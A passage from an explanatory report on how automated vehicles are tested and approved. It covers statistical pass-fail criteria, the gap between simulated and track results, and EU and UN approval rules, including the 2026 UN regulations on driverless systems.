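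Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, object to concentrating on rare cases, citing a study in which over 90% of automated-vehicle crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. This finding is a good reason to test ordinary driving thoroughly, but it does not refute Koopman. Most driving takes place in ordinary conditions, so many crashes will too, and once developers have fixed the common failures, rare ones will make up a larger share of those that remain.

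Only data can show whether the tail is that heavy, and Koopman's own slide puts a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". The 100,000 kinds may also share causes. If a detector misses people in a hundred different costumes, retraining it on varied clothing could fix many cases at once. Koopman allows for this kind of generalisation in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), but adds that a vehicle must also recognise when it faces something new, so that it can stay safe. His more recent *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* looks to remote assistance, in which a person helps the vehicle from a distance, and calls for more serious attention to how well it works.

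### Why one test cannot settle a risk-based rule

An authority also needs a rule for turning test results into a pass or a fail. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (Myers and Saigol, 2020) proposed one for MUSICC, a British scenario database designed for type approval. It distinguishes prescriptive rules, which a vehicle must never break, from risk-based rules, which limit how often something bad may happen.

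One prescriptive rule is that the vehicle must not collide with anyone when all other road users behave reasonably. A single breach reveals a design flaw, so the vehicle fails. But if another driver swerves into its lane, even a good vehicle may crash, and a bad one may escape by luck. One run gives only a severity level, from cosmetic damage to fatal injury. The authority has to combine the results of many runs of the same functional scenario and compare the rate of severe outcomes with

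acceptable rate per test = tolerable rate per hour / occurrences per hour

If the authority tolerates one fatal crash in 10 million hours and the scenario occurs once every 1,000 hours, the acceptable rate is one fatal crash in 10,000 tests, and 30,000 tests without a fatal crash are enough. If the scenario occurs every hour, the authority needs 30 million. The limit for each severity level also includes all more severe outcomes, so a crash counts towards the limit for driving too close.

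Myers and Saigol show that even a large test may not settle whether a vehicle is safe enough. Suppose the acceptable rate is one fatal crash in 10 million tests, and the testers run 10 million. If the authority presumes the vehicle unsafe, zero crashes are not enough to pass it, because a vehicle at the limit would have no fatal crashes 37% of the time. If the authority presumes it safe, two crashes are not enough to fail it, because a vehicle at the limit would have two or more 26% of the time. (Myers and Saigol give 18%, the probability of exactly two.) Even three crashes would not be enough to fail it at the usual 5% significance level.

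If an authority presumes a vehicle is safe until tests show otherwise, a manufacturer can improve its chance of passing by running fewer tests. It therefore makes more sense to require the manufacturer to prove that the vehicle is safe. Where severe outcomes are too rare to measure, Myers and Saigol suggest counting milder ones, such as reduced safety margins. This helps only if vehicles that often drive too close to others also crash more often.

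Another weakness of the rule is that it applies the tolerable rate to each functional scenario separately, so with 100 scenarios, a vehicle's total rate could be up to 100 times the tolerable one. Splitting one scenario into ten would also make the rule more lenient. An authority could prevent both problems by also limiting the weighted sum of the rates across all scenarios.

### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

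Liu and colleagues combine two tests for independent assessors to use. The Behavioral Competency Test works like a driving test, with set scenarios at different levels of risk. The Driving Intelligence Test puts the vehicle in simulated traffic and estimates its overall crash rate, using importance sampling to reduce the number of runs. A vehicle that has learned the set scenarios would still have to handle unscripted traffic, but only behaviour that the traffic model can produce.

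Cui and colleagues propose to stop testing when further runs add little. The growth in coverage, the number of new valid failures, and the width of the confidence interval for the failure rate must all fall below chosen limits over a recent window of runs. The share of simulator artefacts must also be low, and no required condition may be missing. Meeting these criteria doesn't show that the vehicle is good enough, since one that steadily fails a tenth of its runs could meet them. The rule can also end testing too early. With a window of 1,000 runs, a type of failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs has a 90% chance of not appearing.

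Albertini, Araújo and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness*, offer a pass rule for AI products in general. The developer and its clients agree on a minimum score, and testers draw a sample that represents each important group in its real proportion. Software then draws 1,000 new samples of the same size from the test results, with replacement, and uses the spread of their scores to calculate a 95% confidence interval. This technique is called bootstrapping. The final step is an index:

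(mean score − minimum score) / (mean score − lower end of the interval)

The index is above 1 when the whole interval lies above the minimum. Albertini and colleagues call a value below 1 unacceptable and a value above 2 excellent. They tried the method on two systems, one that estimates free space on the cargo decks of oil platforms and one that detects credit card fraud:

| | Cargo deck | Card fraud |
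|---|---|---|
| Correct results | 35 of 42 images (83%) | 8,951 of 9,033 frauds (99.1%) |
| Minimum | 70% | 98% |
| 95% interval | 71.4% to 92.9% | 98.55% to 99.67% |
| Index | 1.12 | 1.98 |

Albertini and colleagues concluded that the deck system could be considered for deployment with continued monitoring. Both systems are now in use. Four AI specialists who reviewed the method found it useful, although two had worked on the systems.

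The index makes the deck result look stronger than it is, because bootstrapping can give too narrow an interval for a sample as small as 42. With an exact calculation, the lower end of the interval is about 69%, which would put the index just below 1, and the system would fail. The published fraud interval, by contrast, is too wide, at almost three times the width expected for 9,033 frauds. With the expected width, the index would be above 5.

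The index also rises with sample size. If the deck system kept the same accuracy on four times as many images, its interval would be about half as wide. Its index would rise to about 2.2, which counts as excellent, although the system would be no better. Its errors occurred in images with shadows, fog on the camera or containers the same colour as the deck, so its accuracy in use will depend on how common those conditions are.

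## Can results from simulation be trusted?

Running tens of thousands of tests is practical only in a simulator, and a run without failures there is evidence of how the vehicle will perform on the road only if simulated results match real ones. The results can differ in two ways, which *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) calls false alarms and false confidence. A false alarm is a simulated failure that would not happen in reality. False confidence arises when the vehicle passes in the simulator but would fail on the road.

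False confidence matters more for approval than false alarms do. After a false alarm, engineers have a specific scenario that they can repeat on a test track, and if the vehicle copes there, they have mainly lost time. When a simulation gives false confidence, they have nothing to investigate, and the authority may approve a dangerous vehicle. False alarms still do some harm, because developers who trust them may alter software that works.

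False confidence also weakens the zero-failure bound. Suppose the simulator reproduces a share s of the failures that would occur on the road. After n runs without a failure, the highest plausible failure rate is

3 / (n × s)

instead of 3 / n. With 30,000 clean runs and s = 0.5, the limit is one failure in 5,000 instead of one in 10,000, and testers can make up the difference by doubling the number of runs. But if the simulator does not model glare, s is zero for failures that glare causes, and no number of runs sets a limit on them.

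### Where the gap arises

Lambertenghi and colleagues divide a test into six components: the road and weather, the other road users, perception, the vehicle's estimate of its own position, its steering and braking, and the computer that runs the driving software. Each can be real or simulated, and an error in any of them can change the result.

The simplest sensor model takes the position of every object from the simulator and passes it straight to the driving software. *Proofs-of-Concept Final Report*, by Gruyer, Régnier and colleagues, describes how the car-parts maker Valeo used one in PRISSMA. Valeo simulated an automated car turning across a cyclist's path, with 30 combinations of cyclist speed and starting distance, and six ended in a collision. Such a test can expose errors in planning or control, but it cannot show the car failing to detect the cyclist. More detailed models calculate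 what a camera or lidar would receive, though a simulated lidar may return fewer points than a real one.

**Rendered images.** Small differences in rendering can change what a neural network detects, and it is hard to predict which ones will. Developers now use generative models to make simulated images more realistic, but these models can also change the content. In one example from Gruyer and colleagues, the model removed the raindrops from a simulated scene and made the fog look smoky. The image may look more like a photograph, but it no longer tests the detector in rain. Lambertenghi and colleagues add that a generated image is still synthetic even if the model was trained on real recordings.

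**Tyres and brakes.** The shuttle in the heavy shower hit the pedestrian because it needed 7.9 metres to stop and detected them only 7 metres away. If the simulator had assumed braking of 4 m/s² on the wet road instead of 3 m/s², the shuttle would have stopped in 6.6 metres and passed the test.

Simulated pedestrians often follow a fixed path. A real pedestrian might jump back, avoiding a crash that happens in the simulation, or freeze in front of the car, causing one that doesn't. Track tests have the same weakness, because a dummy on a moving platform does not react to the car either. Close agreement between simulator and track results is therefore weak evidence of how the vehicle would cope with real people.

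### The same scenario in simulation and on a track

Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed on the gap between simulation and reality, 76% try to reduce it, most often by making scenarios, road users or sensor data more realistic. Almost all report some measurement, but only 61 combine measures from more than one of four groups: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Combining them matters because a study that shows only that a simulated image looks like a real one cannot establish that the car would brake in both cases.

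In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) directly compared outcomes in simulation and at a real test site for one scenario, in which an automated car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates partway and walks on. The team built a digital copy of part of the site, GoMentum Station in California. They varied when the pedestrian set off, the distance walked before hesitating and the length of the hesitation. They counted a run as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other.

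About 2% of 1,294 simulated cases were unsafe. The team chose seven cases and ran them 23 times on the track, with a real car and a pedestrian dummy:

| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Track results matched the simulation in 62.5% of runs for unsafe cases and 93.3% of runs for safe ones. One of the five matching unsafe runs ended in a collision with the dummy. Even if all the runs were independent, the 95% intervals would be wide, at 24% to 91% for the unsafe cases and 68% to 99.8% for the safe ones.

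The 93.3% figure also offers limited reassurance, because simulated passes vastly outnumber simulated failures. If one in 15 of the roughly 1,268 cases that passed in simulation were unsafe on the track, the simulator would miss about 85 dangerous cases and correctly identify about 16. This overstates the problem, since the team deliberately picked many of its safe cases from near the unsafe ones. Still, even a small error rate among passes can mean that the simulator misses more dangerous cases than it finds.

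In the one false pass, the car stayed at least 5.85 metres from the pedestrian in simulation, the second-largest distance among the seven cases, but came within 1.94 metres on the track. A tester who looked only at the simulated distance would have considered the case safe. Fremont and colleagues had marked it as marginal because slightly different settings led to failures, and in this case those failures were a better warning than the simulated distance.

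Some of the disagreement came from the track. In five runs of another case, the minimum distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres. The equipment could not start the dummy automatically at the right moment, so someone started it by hand after a countdown. To remove this source of error, the team took the actual timings from four track runs and simulated each of them five times. They then compared the car's paths in two ways, with units that combine metres and seconds:

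| Measure | Track against simulation | Repeated simulations against each other |
|---|---|---|
| Worst deviation (Skorokhod distance) | 5.1 to 10.9 | 1.1 to 3.7 |
| Average deviation (dynamic time warping) | 0.9 to 1.4 | 0.2 to 0.4 |

The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, perhaps because the simulator did not accurately model a slight uphill slope. Fremont and colleagues concluded that their simulator could find useful track tests but was not accurate enough to guarantee anything about the real car. The repeated simulations differed because of the driving software or its connection to the simulator, so passing a single simulation may depend on chance.

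They also attributed four of the six unsafe track runs to planning, one to a wrong prediction of the pedestrian's path and one, the collision, to perception, because the software had failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. A simulator with an ideal sensor model like Valeo's could not have reproduced that perception error.

### The PRISSMA trials

PRISSMA planned five trials that combined simulation with physical testing, but only some of them got as far as a comparison:

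| Trial | Simulated part | Physical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Automated bus-stop service | The vehicle, its sensors, the track and seven weather conditions | Perception software not yet installed in the real car |
| Valeo's urban driving | Everything except the driving software | Planned with the same software |
| Openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system | Camera, radar and positioning signals | Planned, with the interface still in development |
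| Inria and Transpolis | Road users added to a real car's lidar data | A real dummy in place of the virtual pedestrian |
| Cerema and LNE | Fog added to real videos, and fully simulated scenes | Videos of people walking through artificial fog |

In the bus-stop trial, the simulated vehicle crashed in moderate and heavy rain with both detectors tested, but not in fog or clear weather. Without a matching physical test, nobody can tell whether these crashes reveal a real weakness or are false alarms.

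The trial by the research institute Inria and the test site Transpolis offers the most direct comparison of virtual and physical tests. A real automated Renault Zoé drove on a test track while software inserted virtual road users into its lidar data. In one scenario, a pedestrian stepped out from behind a virtual bus. The team ran this scenario 21 times with a virtual pedestrian and 21 times with a dummy. *Carrying Out the Second Evaluation Test Campaign in a Controlled Environment*, by Piperno, Dessaint and colleagues, describes the result with the dummy as slightly worse and the car's behaviour as similar.

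The difference appears larger in their log of the runs. The car hit the virtual pedestrian in 4 of 21 runs (19%), but the safety driver had to brake for the dummy in 10 of 21 (48%). If the true rates were equal, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten, so the evidence is only suggestive. The driver may also have braked in runs where the car would have stopped by itself. Still, the gap suggests that the simulation made the car look safer than it was, which is more dangerous than the opposite error.

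In another scenario from the same log, a virtual car approached the Zoé fast from behind. The Zoé was hit in all ten runs on the first day and steered out of the way in all ten on the second, although the team says it kept every setting constant. If the ten collisions had been spread at random over the 20 runs, the chance of all of them falling on the same day would be about 1 in 92,000. Piperno and colleagues suspect that the Zoé tracked the other car's speed less accurately in the runs that ended in a collision, but this does not explain why it did so only on the first day. Something unrecorded probably changed overnight. Testing on only one of the days would have given a collision rate of either 100% or zero.

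Gruyer and colleagues also report a closer match from a separate French project, 3SA. Engineers recorded a drive on a test track, rebuilt it in a simulator, and showed both versions on a screen to a real camera. The camera's estimates of the distance to the car ahead agreed well between the two versions and with those from the track. This supports using the simulator to test how one car follows another, but it does not show that the camera would detect a simulated pedestrian as reliably as a real one.

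### How a virtual test environment is qualified

An authority needs some way to decide which simulated results to accept. The European Commission requires a "credibility assessment" of the whole chain of simulation tools. In the wording of 2022, it covers what the tools can do, how accurately they reproduce real data, whether their data and algorithms are sound, what training their users need, and whether they suit the vehicle and its ODD. The manufacturer's technical work has five main parts:

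1. Describe the tools, their assumptions and limits, and what the simulation is meant to show.
2. Check the code for errors, estimate numerical errors, and look for inputs that produce unrealistic behaviour.
3. Vary the inputs to find out which ones affect the results most.
4. Compare simulated results with physical ones, using measures such as detection rate, speed over time or the moment of braking.
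5. Estimate the uncertainty in the inputs and models, calculate its effect on the results, and add safety margins where necessary.

For the shuttle, the last step could work like this. If its deceleration on a wet road is between 2.5 and 3.5 m/s², its stopping distance from 20 km/h is between 7.2 and 9.0 metres. A cautious manufacturer would count a simulated test as passed only if the shuttle would have stopped in time even if it needed the full 9.0 metres.

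The manufacturer collects all this in a "simulation handbook", keeps every version of the tools it used for certification, and links each result to the version that produced it. The authority reviews the documents and can choose to run its own physical tests. The assessment ends by defining the range of uses for which the simulator is acceptable.

Whether a simulator passes depends heavily on the measures and tolerances, which the manufacturer proposes and has to justify. Fremont and colleagues' simulator would have passed in all four comparisons with a limit of 1.5 on the average deviation, but failed in all four with a limit of 5 on the worst deviation. An assessor should therefore ask why the chosen measure is relevant to the safety requirement, and whether the simulated and real tests agree on pass or fail results as well as on paths.

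The International Organization for Standardization has published a common method for qualifying virtual test environments, ISO/PAS 34506:2026. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* reports that the method covers three levels: the environment's performance, how its makers developed it, and how testers use it. All three are necessary, because an accurate simulator can still produce a wrong result if someone uses its dry-road tyre model for a test in the rain. The standard can support an application under the UN's new regulation on automated driving but does not replace the regulation's requirements. Wayve, a British developer that contributed to the standard, wants it extended to cover the latest simulation methods.

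Qualification can show that a simulator matched physical tests within a stated tolerance in the scenarios compared, and that competent people built and used it. This does not establish that the vehicle is safe, and it gives much weaker support for the simulator's results in scenarios that nobody has compared. The European Commission wants the validation scenarios to be sufficient for the tools to perform the same way in other scenarios, but no finite set of comparisons can prove that they will. Search algorithms make the problem worse because they tend towards extreme values, where physical data is likely to be scarce.

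Physical comparisons are also slow. By the zero-failure bound, testers would need about 300 track runs, all of them safe, to show that at most 1% of simulated passes are unsafe on the track. Fremont and colleagues did about 25 runs a day, so one scenario would take 12 days. At that pace, showing that at most one simulated pass in a million is unsafe on the track would take over 300 years. For rare failures, an authority therefore has to rely on separate checks of the sensor, brake and traffic models, and on the argument that connects them.

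Repeating simulated failures on the track can reveal false alarms, but not failures that the simulator missed. Testers should therefore reserve a good share of track runs for scenarios that the system passed in simulation, especially those close to failures. They should also include some passes chosen at random, because an error in the simulator may hide a failure far from any simulated one.

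## What do the approval rules for automated vehicles require?

The rules combine a short list of prescribed scenarios with an audit of the manufacturer's work, because an approval authority can run only a few physical tests and cannot accept simulated results without checking them. The most detailed rules in force are in EU Regulation 2022/1426, which covers fully automated vehicles that serve a defined area, drive a fixed route between two hubs, or park themselves.

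### The prescribed scenarios

The European Commission sets minimum requirements for situations that any vehicle may meet inside its ODD. These are the main ones for urban and rural roads:

| Situation | Requirement |
|---|---|
| The vehicle ahead brakes as hard as it can | Avoid a collision |
| A pedestrian crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h, or a cyclist at up to 15 km/h | Avoid a collision at speeds up to 60 km/h |
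| A pedestrian or cyclist emerges from behind something | Reduce the impact speed by at least 20 km/h |
| The automated vehicle turns into or across traffic that has priority | Leave enough time for a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 3 m/s² |
| Another road user cuts in | Avoid a collision above a minimum time to collision |

The requirement for hidden pedestrians is weak. A car that approaches at 50 km/h and hits a child at 30 km/h would meet it.

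For cut-ins, the minimum time to collision is

v / (2β) + ρ + τ / 2

where v is the closing speed, β the vehicle's maximum braking, ρ the delay before it starts to brake, and τ the time the brakes take to reach full force. The first term is the time allowed for braking itself. A vehicle that brakes steadily until the closing speed is zero covers v² / (2β) metres of the gap, and dividing by v turns this distance into a time to collision. The last term is half of τ because the brakes work at about half strength while they build up.

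For most vehicles, the Commission assumes that β is 6 m/s², ρ is 0.1 seconds and τ is 0.3 seconds. In the earlier cut-in at 100 and 70 km/h, v is 8.33 m/s, so the minimum is

8.33 / 12 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.94 seconds

or a gap of 7.9 metres. The other car left 10 metres, a time to collision of 1.2 seconds, so the automated car must avoid it. A bus with standing passengers need not, because hard braking could throw them to the floor. The Commission assumes that such a bus brakes at only 2.4 m/s² when a vehicle cuts in, which raises the minimum to 1.90 seconds, or 15.8 metres.

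Testers measure the time to collision when the other road user is more than 30 centimetres into the lane. The requirement applies only if that road user was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand.

The formula uses the same reaction time for every vehicle, so a manufacturer whose system takes one second to react cannot call the 10-metre cut-in unavoidable.

The requirement also applies in all weather. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², it would need 1.29 seconds and would hit the other car. The manufacturer could exclude wet roads from the ODD or make the car drive more slowly on them. At 90 km/h instead of 100, the car would have 1.8 seconds with the same gap and would need only 0.94.

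A manufacturer may depart from these parameters if it documents its assumptions and shows that the vehicle is still free of unreasonable risk. Data from vehicles in service must support those assumptions, but a new type of vehicle has no such data yet.

### The careful-driver benchmark

The EU rules build on UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, where the car drives itself on motorways while a driver remains available to take over. The Commission still refers to the regulation for lane changes and for pedestrians on motorways. In situations that its specific requirements do not cover, Regulation 157 requires the system to limit the risk at least as well as a competent and careful driver could.

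This benchmark is easy to explain to the public, but it can allow an automated system to react as slowly as a person. Suppose a careful driver needs one second to start braking and the other values stay the same. The minimum time to collision in the cut-in would then be 1.84 seconds, so the driver would hit the car that left only 1.2 seconds. A system judged only by this benchmark could hit that car too and still pass.

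A careful driver may do better than the formula in other ways, such as by slowing down beside a parked van before anyone appears. The Commission requires such "anticipatory behaviour" towards hidden pedestrians and cyclists, but sets no figure that a tester could check.

### Deriving further scenarios

The prescribed scenarios are only a minimum. The manufacturer must generate others to cover reasonably foreseeable critical situations in its ODD, and document how it did so. The Commission's principles amount to five steps:

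1. List the objects in the ODD and what each might do. The Commission's own examples include animals, debris and shopping trolleys.
2. Pair each event with a suitable response. If an oncoming vehicle strays into the lane, for example, the automated vehicle may slow down, stop, or move aside. These pairs give the nominal scenarios.
3. Derive critical scenarios by pushing the nominal ones to extreme values, or by hazard analysis.
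4. Add failures of components and, where the vehicle depends on remote support, failures of that support.
5. Choose values for the parameters and justify them with recorded driving, accident data or studies of driver behaviour.

The values for critical scenarios should go beyond those already found in databases. For example, if the closest cut-in recorded in a database left a gap of 8 metres, a manufacturer cannot assume that no driver will ever leave only 6 metres.

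A French methodological document, *Driving scenarios for safety demonstration of automated systems*, criticises the EU scenarios for mostly involving only two road users, the automated vehicle and one other. It adds vehicles that hide someone from view or block the planned manoeuvre. These additions are useful because an automated vehicle could handle a cut-in and a stationary lorry separately, but fail when a car cuts in and the lorry blocks the way round that car.

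The authority has to check that the manufacturer's tests give "reasonable coverage" of the chosen scenarios. It may consider minimum coverage thresholds, but the Commission does not set any. Researchers have not established how much coverage is enough either, so the assessor has to judge whether the coverage is reasonable.

### Acceptance criteria

The manufacturer also proposes its own limit on the remaining risk. The limit must take account of accident data where available, the performance of carefully driven vehicles and the state of the art. The Commission suggests an indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in 10 million hours, based on accidents involving buses, coaches, lorries and cars in the EU. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it.

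Under the zero-failure bound, it would take 30 million hours of driving without a death to show with 95% confidence that a vehicle meets this limit. A hundred vehicles driving day and night would need 34 years. The manufacturer therefore has to argue that the vehicle meets this target, using tests as part of the evidence.

The Commission requires that an automated vehicle not increase risk compared with human driving, either overall or in any safety-relevant scenario. Fewer rear-end collisions therefore cannot make up for a higher risk to cyclists. To compare risk in each scenario properly, a manufacturer needs to know how often human drivers crash in it, but police records are least complete for minor crashes.

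### Who chooses the tests

The manufacturer declares the limits of its system, and the authority then chooses which combinations of speed, target, position and road curvature to test within those limits. This makes it harder to tune a vehicle to the tests. The authority must record the values it chose so that others can repeat the tests.

The authority also has to run or witness a minimum set of physical tests, where they fall within the vehicle's ODD. The tests cover lane keeping, lane changes, junctions, traffic rules, obstacles, following, cut-ins and parking, among other things. Some check that the vehicle is not too cautious. It must not brake harder than 5 m/s² for something it could safely drive over, such as a manhole cover or a small branch. Some of the cut-in tests must make a collision unavoidable, so that the authority can see whether the vehicle at least reduces the severity.

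Testers also inject faults and compare the vehicle's reaction with the manufacturer's hazard analysis. The detailed analysis is confidential and stays with the manufacturer, but the authority can inspect it, for example at the manufacturer's offices. The quality of an approval therefore depends heavily on the inspectors, who must be competent in ISO 26262, which covers faults, and ISO 21448, which covers functional insufficiencies.

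The manufacturer also needs a certificate for its safety management system, the processes it uses to design, test, monitor and correct its vehicles. The certificate lasts up to three years, and the authority can withdraw it after finding serious problems that the manufacturer does not fix immediately.

### Automated parking as an example

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) adds detailed rules for automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself to a parking space and back. The car may not exceed 30 km/h, and it must avoid every collision with a road user or obstacle in its direction of travel, even after a very late cut-in. The rules for driving on the road don't require cars to avoid every such collision.

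Much depends on the "smallest relevant object", the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. The tester places it in each of these eight positions, where the car park has them:

- On the car's path, at least one vehicle length from the parking space
- On the path just behind a curve
- Near the top of a downward ramp
- On the flat just beyond the bottom of a downward ramp
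- In the middle of a parking space
- Near the bottom of an upward ramp
- On the flat just beyond the top of an upward ramp
- Behind a curve on a ramp

The car must stop before the object and drive on once the tester removes it. The ramps matter because a car's sensors tilt with it. At the top of a downward ramp, the car is still level and its sensors may point above a small child just below the edge.

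The manufacturer specifies the smallest relevant object. If it chooses a standing child, the eight tests will not show whether the car detects a crawling toddler. The car must still avoid hitting a crawling toddler, so an authority would be wise to add a test with one.

The manufacturer also sets the maximum speed for the car park, within the 30 km/h limit. With the braking values from the cut-in formula, a car needs 7.9 metres to stop from 30 km/h. If a child could step out from behind a pillar 3 metres ahead, the car would have to pass the pillar at no more than about 17 km/h.

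Other tests check sensors, wireless connections and equipment in the car park. Testers cover a sensor, interrupt the wireless signal, and randomly place hard-to-detect objects on the car's path. These objects may have a uniform surface, reflect light, or contrast poorly with the background. The CV-HAZOP list also includes uniform and reflective surfaces.

The authority sets the pass and fail criteria and can require the manufacturer to run additional scenarios within the ODD. This flexibility is useful because the function may operate in very different car parks. But an approval from one member state is valid throughout the EU, so a manufacturer could apply where the criteria are least strict. Common guidance can reduce the differences between authorities' criteria. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025), written for the Commission's Joint Research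 Centre, gives some guidance on approval tests and the ODD.

Since 2022, the EU has let manufacturers register at most 1,500 fully automated vehicles of each type per year. The Commission is now lifting this limit for automated parking, because the technology is ready for large-scale production and UN rules on steering and braking now cover cars that can switch between manual and automated driving. The Commission describes parking as the starting point, so other uses may follow.

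### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted international rules for driverless systems, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. The forum belongs to the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), but China, Japan and the United States also take part.

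The rules come in two texts because countries belong to two different agreements. UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement, whose members can recognise one another's type approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a 1998 agreement, whose members bring the technical rules into national law.

Under the proposed global regulation, recorded in UNECE's *ADS* (2026), manufacturers must test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads. They must also have a safety management system and a safety case, and monitor their vehicles after deployment. The overall standard is that the system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*.

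**Scenarios and the ODD.** As in the EU, manufacturers start from the ODD. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*, an index of the drafts, lists an annex on "ODD-based Behavioural Competencies and Scenario Identification Approach". A behavioural competency is something the vehicle must be able to do in its ODD, such as giving way to a cyclist. Regulation 185 (ECE/TRANS/WP.29/2026/137) includes a table of what other road users may do. According to UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026), the table describes the behaviour of animals in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists.

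According to that record, an expert from the organisation Sentient Futures also proposed in May 2026 counting animals as "other road users", which could change what a vehicle has to handle. Some experts asked whether vehicles would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the question.

The rules set few fixed pass marks. Japan's representative, who co-chairs the drafting group, explained in March 2026 that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests (UNECE, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, also contrasts the safety case with a single performance threshold.

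The European Commission took a similar approach in 2022 because it considered automated driving too complex to assess by performance requirements and tests alone. It also requires documents showing that the system is free of unreasonable risk. The 30 million hours needed to check the death rate support this view. A fixed pass mark would also have to suit both a shuttle travelling at 20 km/h and a lorry on a motorway.

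The disadvantage is that two authorities may judge the same argument differently. UNECE is drafting guidance to reduce this risk. The draft explains how to define an ODD, structure a safety case and run confirmatory tests, and it sets thresholds for reporting serious events. But the forum will not vote on the guidance until March 2027 at the earliest, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). Regulation 185 could therefore take effect before the guidance is ready.

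Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to the members of the 1958 agreement in a notice dated 30 July 2026, which opened a six-month objection period. Unless more than one-fifth of the members object in that time, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force the same day, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. UN News reported in June that the new rules would probably enter into force in about a month, but Regulation 185 cannot do so before the objection period ends.

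The forum's vote established Global Technical Regulation 26, but the regulation does not bind manufacturers until a country brings it into national law.

### China, the United Kingdom and the United States

**China.** China is writing more detailed rules than the UN's. In January 2026, its representative told the UN working group that China's national regulation was based on the draft global regulation, with additional and more specific provisions to suit its regulatory system. More detailed requirements make vehicles easier to compare and leave less to the assessor's judgment. But if the requirements include fixed tests, developers can tune their vehicles to those tests.

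**United Kingdom.** The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for safety principles under which automated vehicles must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, a benchmark close to the one in Regulation 157. *Adapting Approval Regulations to Accommodate Automated Vehicles* presents earlier work by Seidl, Edwards and colleagues, whom the government commissioned to propose ways to classify these vehicles and set technical requirements for them. The rules may differ in Northern Ireland, because the UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* treats EU Regulation 2022/1426 as within the scope of the Northern Ireland Protocol.

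**United States.** American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so no authority approves a type before sale, and oversight depends more on what happens after vehicles reach the road. In January 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) asked for comments on the draft global regulation, including on possible conflicts with federal safety standards. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that a country may adopt all or part of such a regulation, or give written notice that it cannot. The agency is also updating its voluntary guidance and accepts comments until July 2027. The possible chapters NHTSA (2026) lists include safety cases, safety management and testing methods. Incident reporting is already compulsory, although NHTSA (2026) has reduced the requirements to focus on safety-critical information.

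### Monitoring after approval

EU manufacturers also have a legal duty to report how their approved vehicles perform:

| Deadline | What they report |
|---|---|
| Without delay | Collisions with the system engaged that cause an injury needing medical help, an airbag deployment, or damage above a certain threshold |
| Within one month | Problems that need a remedy, such as driving outside the ODD or failing to reach a safe stop, and new scenarios that led to a safety modification |
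| Every year | All of these, plus misuse, tampering, maintenance problems and other events, as totals per hour or kilometre |

The yearly report must show that the vehicle's performance is consistent with its assessment before approval. The vehicle records each emergency manoeuvre, failure and detected collision along with the software version, so investigators can tell whether a problem began with an update. DGITM also stresses the value of this feedback for generating scenarios. For example, a failure that nobody predicted can become a test for later vehicles.

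In *A Laboratory on the Road*, Eriksson (2026) sees this arrangement as a real-world experiment on the public. Eriksson argues that the EU regulation leaves the uncertainty unresolved at approval, and that authorities and manufacturers keep adjusting the rules and the technology after vehicles reach the market, which removes the boundary between testing and deployment.

Regulators say that the approval process reduces the risk to an acceptable level before vehicles enter service, and that the manufacturer remains responsible for safety throughout the vehicles' life. The FIA, the international motoring federation, supports the UN rules but describes them in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* as a beginning rather than definitive validation of the technology.

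Eriksson is right that much of the uncertainty remains, but the amount differs by type of failure. An authority can check before approval whether a car avoids a 10-metre cut-in. It cannot check the death rate, and monitoring takes time to do so. Suppose a manufacturer registers 1,500 vehicles and each runs ten hours a day. In one year, they would drive about 5.5 million hours:

| True death rate | Expected deaths in the first year | Chance of no deaths |
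|---|---|---|
| At the Commission's indicative limit | 0.5 | 58% |
| Twice the limit | 1.1 | 33% |
| Ten times the limit | 5.5 | 0.4% |

The authorities would almost certainly notice a system ten times as dangerous as the limit, but only after people had died. They could not distinguish a system twice as dangerous as the limit from one that meets it. Injuries and less severe crashes would give an earlier warning because they are more common.

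No manufacturer could collect 30 million hours of driving before approval, so waiting for certainty is not realistic. Limiting the number of vehicles is a sensible compromise because it limits the harm while the evidence accumulates. Lifting that limit is easier to defend for parking than for road traffic, where speeds are higher and a vehicle has less time to stop.

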